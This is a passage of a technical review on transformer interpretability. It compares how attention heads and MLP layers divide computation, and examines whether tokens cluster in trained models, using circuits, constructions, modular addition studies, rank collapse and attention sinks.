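Finding a repeated word is another kind of comparison. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. This task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of such sentences. The task became a standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

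The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both groups output information about where the first "John" was. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. Franco and colleagues later studied one of these heads, head 9 in layer 9, feature by feature.

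The information about "John" works mostly as a pointer. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that signalled a different position. This hurt performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large.

When the researchers averaged everything outside the 26 heads except the MLP layers, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They could also use the mechanism to mislead the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

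The most important step here is the duplicate-token heads' comparison of the second "John" with earlier words. On sequences of random tokens, two of these heads attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token, as expected. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether the QK matrix itself detects matching tokens, so the evidence for the comparison is weaker than the evidence for the boundary heads.

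Attention alone can solve a symbolic version of indirect object identification. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models without MLP layers or normalisation on a version with six names. The model sees two different names, then one of them again, and has to produce the other. A single layer with one head divided its probability about equally between the two names. With two heads of half the size, and the same total number of parameters, the model was always right.

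According to Adhikari, one head writes roughly the sum of the correct and the incorrect name, and the other roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. The incorrect name largely cancels out. This shows that attention layers can solve the task, but it is weak evidence that they detect duplicates, because the fixed order of the names permits a simpler method. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the vectors of the three names, one head can copy the first two and the other can subtract the third, which gives

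$$v_1 + v_2 - v_3.$$

If the third name repeats the first, this leaves $v_2$, and if it repeats the second, it leaves $v_1$. The model only has to attend to fixed positions, not compare the names. One head cannot do this because it would have to copy some names with a plus sign and another with a minus sign.

The trained model may well use a mixture of methods. But in a single layer, the ratio of a head's attention to the first two names cannot depend on which of them is repeated, because each attention score depends only on the final position and the name's position. Adhikari's report that the second head attends to the unrepeated name can therefore be true only of averages over many prompts. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score does not measure performance on unseen combinations.

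Adhikari's two-layer model, with one head per layer, is more like GPT-2. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the first layer's output no longer reached the second layer's queries. It fell by about 93% when the output was cut off from the values instead, and by about 27% when it was cut off from the keys. In this model, the first head's output affects where the second head attends.

### How far the division of labour can absorb these cases

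A defender of the division of labour can reply that earlier MLP layers may have built the features that heads compare. The defender could also define routing to include any comparison a head uses to choose where to attend, since the head has to make that choice somehow.

Neither reply works for the boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues traced the count back to heads in layer 0, which read the token embeddings before any MLP layer has run. They also found that attention outputs affect the count four times as much as MLP outputs do, so they left the MLP layers out of their analysis. They don't report whether the count would survive without the MLP layers, and MLP layers have more opportunity to contribute in the open models, where the count is clearest in later layers. Calling the comparison routing doesn't help much either, because the useful information is how much attention the newline gets,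 not what the newline contains. If routing includes subtracting one number from another and outputting the result, the claim that heads only route doesn't exclude any kind of computation.

The counting itself is a less clear counterexample, because adding up token lengths is linear and the moderate version of the claim reserves only nonlinear work for the MLP layers. The simple one-head counter comes close to addition. The real heads do more than add, because their attention switches from the newline to other tokens at different distances, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve that later heads can rotate.

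MLP layers may still do much of the last step. Late in the model, some features activate only if the next word is longer than the remaining space. The model represents these two lengths in almost perpendicular subspaces there, so a single plane through the space of their summed representations separates the words that fit from those that don't. A neuron can make this separation by activating only on one side of the plane, although Gurnee and colleagues do not show which components make it here.

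The point about earlier features is partly right for the concordance heads. The query feature at "23" already represents numbers that are five apart, so other components must have related 23 to 18 before the head compares the difference with 5. Kamath and colleagues do not trace where this feature comes from. Earlier layers could also have added information about colour to "banana", in which case the head would only need to match two colours.

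Even then, the head's attention indicates whether the statement is true. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the features the heads read at "banana" were generic noun features, and that differences in these features between the two prompts did not explain the different answers. The two prompts clearly differed in which heads attended to "banana". Similarly, the head that picks out the foreign city in a list already identifies it through its attention pattern.

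Antonym heads fit the division of labour better, at least in principle. If the OV circuit turns "small" into "large", it uses a fixed linear map, which the usual description of attention allows. But a fixed linear map can store many pairs. If the input directions $u_m$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix $\sum_m w_m u_m^{\top}$ turns each $u_m$ into its partner $w_m$. The number of pairs is limited only by the number of independent directions the head can carry. Such a head would look up word associations, which most accounts assign to MLP layers.

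The routing reply is most convincing for indirect object identification. The answer is a copy of a name in the text, and the earlier heads mainly direct the name-mover heads to it. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as routing information between positions. The MLP layers' contribution is unclear because the main experiments left them untouched. In a separate test, averaging out the first MLP layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Averaging out any one of the other eleven had little effect, but averaging out all eleven together changed the preference for the right name from about 3.6 to −1.1 in logits. Removing so many layers at once disrupts much more than this task, so the result does not show that they take part in finding the repeated name.

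Which component makes a comparison can also depend on details of the architecture. In Behrens and colleagues' counting task, attention could make the comparison when there was a start token, and one neuron was enough to read off the count. Without a start token, models with softmax attention came close to perfect accuracy only if they had more than 32 neurons, 32 being the number of different tokens. The MLP layer then had to check the mixed vector for every token it might contain.

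## The view that either component can do the other's work

The counting models that Behrens and colleagues trained suggest that the division of labour may result from training and architecture rather than necessity. On this view, both kinds of layer are flexible enough for most jobs, and which one does a given job depends on design details. The evidence comes from proofs that one kind of layer can imitate the other, and from small trained models that split the same task differently.

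Attention can do everything an MLP layer does, but an MLP layer can replace attention only if its designer gives it input from several positions at once.

### Building a neuron out of an attention head

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that one attention head can do the work of one MLP neuron. Their proof uses the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by its sigmoid:

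$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A softmax over two positions is a sigmoid. If the scores are 0 and $-z$, the first position gets weight $e^0/(e^0 + e^{-z})$, which equals $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$.

To reproduce a SiLU neuron with an attention head, Huben and Morris add a "bias" token to the text and let each position attend only to itself and to that token. Let $z = w^{\text{in}}\cdot x$, where $w^{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's input vector, and let $w^{\text{out}}$ be its output vector. The head's QK circuit gives the position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-z$. Its OV circuit maps $x$ to $z\,w^{\text{out}}$ and the bias token to zero. The weighted average is therefore $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\,z\,w^{\text{out}}$, exactly what the neuron would have added. For $z = 2$, the position's weight on itself is 0.88 and the head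 writes $1.76\,w^{\text{out}}$. For $z = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the head writes $-0.24\,w^{\text{out}}$.

A head can also approximate neurons with other activation functions. $\mathrm{SiLU}(kz)/k$ differs from ReLU by at most $0.28/k$, so with $k = 10$ a head could replace the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example and output 0.7997 instead of 0.8. The constant in that neuron requires a coordinate that equals 1 at every position. GELU, the function in GPT-2 and GPT-3, is within about 0.02 of a rescaled SiLU. The proof does not cover gated neurons. A head that uses one vector for the score and another for the value outputs $\mathrm{sigmoid}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$, which is a gated neuron with a sigmoid gate, but models such as Llama use SiLU for the gate.

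Repeating this for every neuron turns a whole transformer into one without MLP layers. The new heads write nothing to the bias token, so the residual connection has to carry it forward. Because the construction relies on residual connections, it does not contradict an earlier proof that attention with neither residual connections nor MLP layers quickly makes all tokens alike. The construction also assumes that normalisation leaves the bias token's extra dimension unchanged, which standard layer normalisation would not do.

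The conversion is computationally inefficient. Each layer of GPT-3 would need 49,152 new heads in addition to its 96. Each new head has one dimension instead of 128 and reuses a neuron's vectors, so the number of parameters hardly changes. But the model would have to replace one large matrix multiplication with many small vector products, and it would compute many scores that the mask then discards.

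The unusual mask is a further difficulty. Huben and Morris show that a model with the ordinary causal mask can imitate it if each position gets its own dimension in the residual stream and the QK matrix contains a constant large enough to outweigh every other score. For GPT-2, they put this constant at more than a billion. Training usually penalises large weights, so it would be unlikely to find or keep such a solution. They hope their result will let researchers apply methods for interpreting heads to MLP layers, and they leave open whether an attention-only model could compete in training or running speed.

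### The two formulas side by side

The two layers also resemble each other without any special construction. We can write both as a sum over a list of vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = \sum_u \sigma\big(w^{\text{in}}_u\cdot x_i + b_u\big)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$$

$$h_i = \sum_{j\le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(k_j\cdot x_i\big)\,v_j, \qquad k_j = \frac{W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \quad v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Each layer compares $x_i$ with one list of vectors and uses the results to decide how much of each vector in a second list to add.

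| | MLP layer | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Source of both lists | Training; the same for every text | The visible tokens |
| Length of the lists | Number of neurons | Number of visible positions |
| Strength of each item | Depends on that item alone, and can be zero for all of them | Depends on all the items; positive, with a sum of one |

In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) interpreted the first formula as a kind of attention. If we replace $\sigma$ with a softmax and drop the constants, the neurons' input vectors become keys and their output vectors become values. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) made the same comparison, which also underlies the idea that MLP layers store facts.

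Sukhbaatar and colleagues then trained language models without MLP layers. They gave each head extra learned keys and values, called persistent vectors, which do not depend on the text. A single softmax divides the head's attention between these vectors and the tokens. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, their model with 114 million parameters reached 0.98 bits per character, the same as a transformer with 209 million. On the text8 benchmark, it was slightly worse than the larger transformer, at 1.08 against 1.07.

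When they removed the persistent vectors, leaving an ordinary transformer without MLP layers, the model performed poorly. A language model can therefore do without a separate MLP layer, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it can do without the learned vectors the MLP layer contains. The model also did worse under strict separation, both when half the heads could attend only to tokens and the other half only to persistent vectors, and when each head used two separate softmaxes. The first change also left half of the persistent vectors unused, but the second kept the number of parameters the same.

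*HyperMLP* (Lu and Yang, 2026) makes the reverse comparison, describing an attention head as a two-layer MLP whose weights come from the context. The attention scores are its hidden layer, with one hidden unit per visible position, so the layer gets wider as the text gets longer. Lu and Yang consider standard attention too rigid because each hidden unit belongs to a single position. They added learned mixing across positions, replaced the softmax with a rescaled ReLU, and found that the resulting models consistently outperformed softmax attention with the same number of parameters.

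Lu and Yang report that even plain ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, often performs as well as softmax attention. Attention may therefore be useful for reasons other than its resemblance to soft clustering, which depends on the weights summing to one.

An MLP layer that reads across positions can come close to replacing attention. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) introduced one such model, a gated MLP called gMLP, which was competitive with the language model BERT in pretraining. Attention kept an advantage on tasks that require matching up parts of different sentences, but making gMLP substantially larger removed it. Adding one small attention head to gMLP worked better still. Lu and Yang point out that such models are inefficient at generating text one token at a time.

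### Counting by comparison or by inventory

Behrens and colleagues call counting "relation-based" when attention compares the tokens and one neuron extracts the result, and "inventory-based" when the MLP layer has a neuron for every token in the alphabet.

An inventory works even if attention gives every position the same unweighted average of the sequence. Take the sequence A, B, D, D, B, B, and suppose each letter has its own direction of length 1. The average contains 3/6 of B and 2/6 of D. At a position with a B, the residual connection adds the B that is already there, giving 1.5 of B. Each neuron measures one letter and subtracts 1. The neuron for B is left with 0.5, and multiplying this by the length of the sequence gives the count, 3. The neuron for D has 2/6 − 1, which is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero, and the MLP layer counts only the letter that the residual connection added.

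The table gives the number of neurons that Behrens and colleagues' constructions need with different attention layers. These counts are for an alphabet of 32 tokens and a residual stream large enough for each token to have its own direction.

| Attention pattern | Start token | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, softmax | Yes | 1 |
| Compares tokens, softmax | No | 32 |
| Compares tokens, no softmax | No | 1 |
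| Same for every input | No | 32 |

Removing the softmax has the same effect as adding a start token, because in both cases the total weight on the sequence's tokens can grow with the count. The trained models largely followed this pattern. When a model could use either method, Behrens and colleagues could not tell which one it used, and its weights showed signs of a mixture of the two.

An inventory for a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 50,000 neurons, so comparison is much cheaper where the architecture allows it.

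### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, is the best-studied case where the split between attention and MLP layers is disputed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. It learned to place the numbers on circles, with five different spacings. The model then has to add angles, as GPT-J does with the digit circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, and this requires products such as $\cos a\cos b$.

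A head can produce such products. The "=" position attends to both numbers, and its query is always the same, so each score depends on one number only. Write $s(a)$ and $s(b)$ for the scores and $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ for the values. The weight on the first number is the sigmoid of $s(a) - s(b)$, which is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)$ when the difference is small. The weighted average then contains the terms

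$$-\tfrac14\big(s(b)\,v(a) + s(a)\,v(b)\big).$$

If $s$ is the cosine of a number's angle and $v$ is its sine, this equals $-\tfrac14\sin(a+b)$. The average also contains terms that each involve only one of the numbers.

Nanda and colleagues found that two of their model's four heads approximately compute second-degree polynomials in sines and cosines, which include products of this kind. The other two heads only strengthen the embeddings. Of the 512 neurons, 433 also fit second-degree polynomials of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues therefore credit the attention and MLP layers together with computing the products.

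In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and attributed the multiplication to attention. They also trained a version with a constant attention pattern, so its heads could only add the two numbers' vectors with equal weight. This version still learned the task, using a method they called the pizza.

The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

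$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{a-b}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{a+b}{2},\ \sin\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum (or exactly opposite), so the MLP layer has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value: $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Shifting the angle by 45 degrees first gives an approximation of $\sin 2t$ in the same way.

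On the digit circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180, so their midpoint is at 216. The two approximations give 0.22 for the cosine of the doubled angle and 0.83 for its sine, which correspond to about 75 degrees. The nearest digit, at 72 degrees, is 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 5 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 6, although the sums differ. Models get around this by combining several circles with different spacings. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza models, which added modulo 59, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. A clock model with three circles was always right.

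In the clock, attention multiplies the inputs, whereas in the pizza no component does, and the nonlinearity comes from the neurons' absolute values. Zhong and colleagues also trained models between the two extremes by blending the learned attention pattern with a constant one. Models with mostly constant attention used the pizza and models with mostly learned attention used the clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider models, the clock appeared only at a higher share of learned attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

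### A challenge to the clock

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disagree that these are two algorithms. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' models, one of each type, and examined what the neurons receive before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both models, as they do when attention only adds the two vectors. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance among neurons that share a frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

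*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that clock and pizza models use the same method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the overlap of these sets gives the sum.

This fits much of the earlier evidence. Applying ReLU to $\cos a + \cos b$ also produces products of the two, so the good fit of second-degree polynomials to Nanda and colleagues' neurons does not show that attention did any multiplying. Their finding about the two heads is harder to explain this way. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the two input numbers influence the output, using the cosine between their gradients. It averaged 0.99 in the model with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with learned attention. Plain averaging in every head would not produce a value as low as 0.33.

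MLP layers can clearly do all the nonlinear computation in modular addition. It is less certain whether attention does part of it when it can. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, modular addition, the standard example of a flexible division of labour, is instead evidence that MLP layers do the computation in both architectures.

### Changing the MLP layer changes what attention learns

A more recent experiment provides better evidence that the division of labour between attention and MLP layers can shift. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) compared an ordinary MLP layer with a mixture of experts in one-layer transformers with about the same total number of parameters. A mixture of experts, which many large models use, divides an MLP layer into several smaller ones, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit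 number, digit by digit, carrying where necessary.

Both designs learned to do this perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli then set the MLP output to zero. The ordinary model got 12% of the digits right, about chance. The model with four experts, one of which was active per token, got 44%. Before this ablation, attention had contributed about 60% of the correct answer's logit in the expert model, compared with 40% in the ordinary one.

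Part of the reason is that each token has less MLP capacity. Removing an ordinary MLP layer the size of a single expert left 24% accuracy. The rest of the effect seems to come from splitting the layer into experts. It doesn't matter whether the split is sensible, because a router with frozen random weights gave 49%, statistically indistinguishable from 44%. Letting each token use two experts reduced the figure to 19%.

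How much of one component's work the other takes over also depends on the task. In modular addition, removing the MLP layer left 7.5% accuracy in the expert model and 1.3% in the ordinary one. In Behrens and colleagues' counting task, removing it reduced both models to about chance accuracy. Small transformers can learn to count with either component frozen, but after the two have trained together, attention cannot do the task without the MLP layer.

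### What a construction shows about trained models

A defender of the division of labour can answer that a proof about possible weights is little evidence about the weights that training finds. Huben and Morris's construction needs tens of thousands of heads, with either an unusual mask or enormous constants. Ordinary heads could do something similar on a small scale, since many already put spare attention on a sink. A head that attends only to the current position and a sink multiplies a linear map of the current position's vector by a sigmoid. But each head supplies only one sigmoid this way, and a layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, compared with 49,152 MLP neurons.

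The construction moves the computing from MLP layers to attention heads, but even in a fully converted model, separate heads would do the two jobs. Some would fetch information from other positions, and the new ones would only compute on the information already at each position.

This reply is weaker against Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose trained language models performed well with heads that did both jobs in one softmax. However, those models had an architecture designed for that purpose. In standard transformers, only measurements can settle which component does what. Llama 3 8B could still do sums after Yan removed nearly half of its attention layers, and that result holds even though other weights could have divided the work differently.

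The constructions undermine any argument that heads cannot compute because of their equations, or that MLP layers must do the computing because they are the nonlinear part. The claimed division of labour then has to rest on evidence from particular models, which may not carry over to other designs. The detailed arithmetic studies used GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3, all of which have ordinary MLP layers. Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that their result holds for large language models, but it gives a reason to repeat those studies on mixture-of-experts models.

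## Whether tokens cluster in trained models

If attention pulls similar tokens together, as the clustering view holds, the vectors at different positions in a trained model should become more alike with depth. They should form several groups that last for many layers, as in the simplified models, and the attention layers should cause most of the change. The view that attention moves information predicts none of this, since copied features can make two tokens more or less alike.

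### Measures of clustering

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors. Tight clusters produce many pairs with a cosine near 1.

Effective rank describes all the tokens at once. Principal directions are directions at right angles to each other, chosen so that each accounts for as much of the tokens' length as possible. If $p_k$ is the share of the total squared length along the $k$-th one, the effective rank is

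$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

This equals 1 if all tokens lie on one line and $m$ if they spread their length equally over $m$ directions. The two measures can disagree, as these arrangements of 100 tokens of length 1 show.

| Arrangement | Pairs with a cosine above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 100% | 1 |
| Two tight clusters at right angles | 49% | 2 |
| Fifty tight pairs, all at right angles | 1% | 50 |
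| Evenly spaced around a circle | 14% | 2 |

The fifty pairs are perfectly clustered but have a high effective rank. The tokens on the circle form no clusters, but their effective rank is as low as that of two tight clusters.

Density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN search for crowded regions separated by emptier ones. Like mean-shift, they need no preset number of clusters, and they can leave a token unassigned. Another approach treats attention weights as connections in a graph and measures how easily the graph splits. The Fiedler value, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the graph, is zero if the graph has two parts with no attention between them, and higher when the graph is harder to cut.

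Tokens that attend to each other need not be similar, though. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) describes a state with 25 clusters by attention but 33 by direction, because four groups of three tokens attend to each other without pointing the same way. Conversely, if all the tokens in a long text coincide, each spreads its attention so thinly that a fixed cutoff would count every token as isolated.

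### ALBERT, GPT-2 and BERT

Rigollet reproduces histograms of pairwise similarity from ALBERT XLarge v2 as evidence that trained models form clusters. ALBERT is a variant of the language model BERT that applies the same weights in every layer, which brings it unusually close to the theory. In the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, the similarities move towards 1 with depth. But this model normally has only 24 layers, so layers 30 and 48 come from running its one block more times than in training.

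Exploratory experiments from 2026 suggest that the extra layers matter. The experimenters ran GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT models on nine texts of up to about 500 tokens, and compared some of the models with copies that had random weights. The smaller ALBERT Base, trained with 12 layers, kept its effective rank until about layer 12, but the rank then fell, and all the tokens had merged by about layer 20. The trained GPT-2 models never collapsed.

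In GPT-2 Large, HDBSCAN placed about half of the tokens in clusters. The share was similar with random weights, so it is weak evidence about what training does. The trained models had around 50 clusters per text, more than the random GPT-2 had, and the tokens within each cluster were less alike. The settings allowed clusters as small as two tokens, and 50 clusters covering half of a 450-token text would average only four or five tokens each.

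The experimenters also tracked the energy $\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}$, which can only rise in the simplified model. It rose steadily in the random GPT-2 but not in any of the trained models, whatever the text or the value of $\beta$. Training therefore seems to counteract the tendency to cluster that the theory describes.

The attention graphs of the trained models were easier to split than those of the random ones, so attention became more grouped with training. But in GPT-2 Large, from about layer 7, unclustered tokens received almost 90% of the attention, although they made up only about half of the text. If heads mainly gathered similar tokens, we would expect more attention within clusters. The experiments used small, older models and very few texts, and they did not establish what the members of a cluster have in common.

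### Rank collapse

The behaviour of the random models fits earlier work on rank collapse, in which all token vectors become nearly identical. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studied networks of attention layers without residual connections or MLP layers. It proved that the token vectors in these networks approach a single vector doubly exponentially with depth if the weights are small enough.

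It happens so fast because each layer roughly cubes the tokens' deviations from a common vector. If those deviations have size $\varepsilon$, the attention patterns of two positions differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$, because the difference depends on a query's deviation multiplied by a key's. The head applies these patterns to vectors that differ by about $\varepsilon$, so its outputs differ by about $\varepsilon^3$. Ignoring constants, a deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

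Residual connections counter this collapse by carrying the original vectors past every attention layer. MLP layers can slow it by enlarging small differences between vectors, which Dong and colleagues described as a "tug-of-war" with attention. They tested three transformer architectures before and after training, and found that pure attention collapsed quickly and that residual connections did the most to prevent this. They also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role.

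Later work reaches a different conclusion about normalisation. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) summarises a proof that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to the maximum. According to *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), even with residual connections, models without normalisation can collapse, and so can deep attention-only models with post-normalisation.

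Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, gives residual connections more credit and MLP layers less. For almost every input whose rank is below the maximum, adding the attention output to the residual stream raises the rank. This guarantee is weak because it concerns exact rank, and tokens that differ only in the ninth decimal place can still have full rank. Cirrincione also argues that only MLP layers can create directions outside the span of the original token vectors. That is hard to reconcile with the first result, since attention cannot raise the rank without adding such a direction.

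In an untrained model, one can calculate how much each layer changes the similarity between tokens. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity as the share of the tokens' total squared length that comes from their average vector. It is 1 when all the tokens are identical. Before training, a head attends about equally to all visible positions, so it mostly averages them. By their formula, one attention layer raises the similarity by about 0.026 for a long text with a similarity of 0.5. An MLP layer lowers the similarity by at most about 0.011. When they subtracted the even averaging from the attention pattern, the similarity largely stopped growing.

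They also trained 48-layer models with post-normalisation, some of which collapsed. In those models the gradients shrank before reaching the earlier layers, so training could not undo the collapse. The collapsed models did little better than predicting each token at its overall frequency. With pre-normalisation, token similarity grows more slowly at initialisation, as in the simplified models.

At initialisation, then, the clustering view is about right. Attention makes tokens more alike, and MLP layers only slightly reduce the effect.

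### Attention sinks

A trained head can avoid averaging by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn attention sinks for this reason. On a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the special start-of-text token. One first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe if one has just occurred. Otherwise it attends to the start token, and its output is very small because that token has the shortest value vector.

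To test whether sinks limit mixing, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further in Gemma 7B when they removed the start token. The test is imperfect because removing a token the model relies on may disrupt more than mixing. But they also found stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, where the risk of collapse should be greater.

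Sinks also distort the measurements. The first token's vector often becomes extremely long in the middle layers, and one long vector can lower the effective rank even if no two tokens are alike. For example, 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have an effective rank of 100. If the first grows to length 100, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the effective rank falls to 1.1, although the angles have not changed.

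*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports this in trained models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. When the first token's vector grew by a factor of a thousand or more, heads began to use that token as a sink, and the entropy of the shares $p_k$ (the logarithm of the effective rank) fell sharply.

When the researchers removed only what the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B writes at the first position, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. Some other models lengthen the first token's vector in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces these extreme activations to a single layer.

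A low effective rank in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that tokens have clustered. The sink may also explain the odd result from GPT-2 Large. If HDBSCAN left the first token unclustered, that token alone could account for much of the attention that unclustered tokens received. And the sink complicates the division of labour, since here an MLP layer's output at one position determines where heads throughout the model attend.

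### Groups in attention patterns

The best evidence that attention can group things usefully comes from experiments that ask models to cluster data. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, gave models lists of 10 to 50 data points drawn from two to five clusters and asked for a cluster label for each point. Llama 3.1 8B's labels were 74% accurate.

The researchers then ignored the model's answers and measured how strongly the data points attended to each other, averaged over the heads of a layer. They fed these weights to spectral clustering, an algorithm that cuts a graph where its connections are weakest. This reached 85% with the best layer.

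Part of the advantage comes from picking the best layer afterwards. The table shows results for two clouds of nearly Gaussian data when the researchers used layer 23 throughout.

| Data and model | Clustering from layer 23's attention | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, original model | 79% | 77% |
| Three dimensions, original model | 85% | 71% |
| One dimension, fine-tuned model | 75% | 94% |
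| Three dimensions, fine-tuned model | 97% | 100% |

The original model's attention contained information about the groups that its answers did not use well, so clustering by attention worked better than asking the model for the groups. Fine-tuning on clustering problems reversed that ranking, so attention's early advantage reflected the model's trouble with the output task as much as the quality of the groups. The raw attention weights also had to be corrected for position because, for example, the second point always attended heavily to the first, however different the two were.

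These patterns fit the claim that heads select similar items, but they don't show that the items' vectors merge, or how much the model relies on the patterns. Before fine-tuning, the data points attended to others in their own cluster, but the labels did not. After fine-tuning, the labels showed the same pattern, which suggests that the model had learned to use the groups. Disabling the heads involved would be a stronger test of whether the model relies on them.

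Groups also appear in ordinary text. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the outputs of attention heads at different positions in a model with 12 heads per layer. In the final layers, the outputs were similar mainly for tokens in the same sentence. The layer-by-layer comparison covers only one text, and the similarity within sentences could reflect how close the tokens are as much as what they mean.

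Grouping could be useful to the model, or it could be a side effect of averaging that trained weights have to counteract. I think the side-effect explanation fits whole token vectors better, because trained models keep them further apart than models with random weights do and have attention sinks that limit mixing. The view that grouping is useful has better support for attention patterns, including those of the filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

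The two readings can also apply at different depths. In the theoretical model of *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), tokens stay nearly clustered through most of the middle layers. Trained MLPs in the last layers can then move them apart in a direction that reduces the loss.

### Measuring attention and MLP layers separately

Most of these measurements compare one block with the next, so they cannot show whether the attention layer or the MLP layer changed the clustering. Measuring clustering before and after every attention layer and every MLP layer of a trained model would settle this. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) reports part of this experiment, using effective rank.

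Eliasof first measured effective rank in 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and rose again towards the last layer. In Pythia 410M, the curve was nearly flat before training and developed its dip as training went on. If compression were only a built-in tendency that training resists, the dip would be present before training and shrink as training went on.

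For Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Eliasof also recorded the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP layer. At the most compressed layer, attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP layer lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The directions were the same for both models on all three benchmarks. If attention clusters the tokens and MLP layers separate them again, attention should lower the effective rank and MLP layers should raise it, as they do in the untrained models of Wang, Han and their co-authors.

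The result is weaker evidence against the clustering view than it looks, because an MLP layer that lengthens the first token would also lower the effective rank. Eliasof subtracts the average token before measuring, but this does not solve the problem. The dip still appeared in 91% of cases when every vector was rescaled to the same length after the subtraction, but rescaling does not solve the problem either. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has length 1,000, the other 99 have length 1, and all are at right angles to each other. The average then has a length of about 10, and subtracting it gives the other 99 tokens a large shared component, which raises their cosines with each other from 0 to about 0.99.

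The Pythia result has another problem. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP layer never receives the state that Eliasof recorded after attention. The Qwen result does not have this problem.

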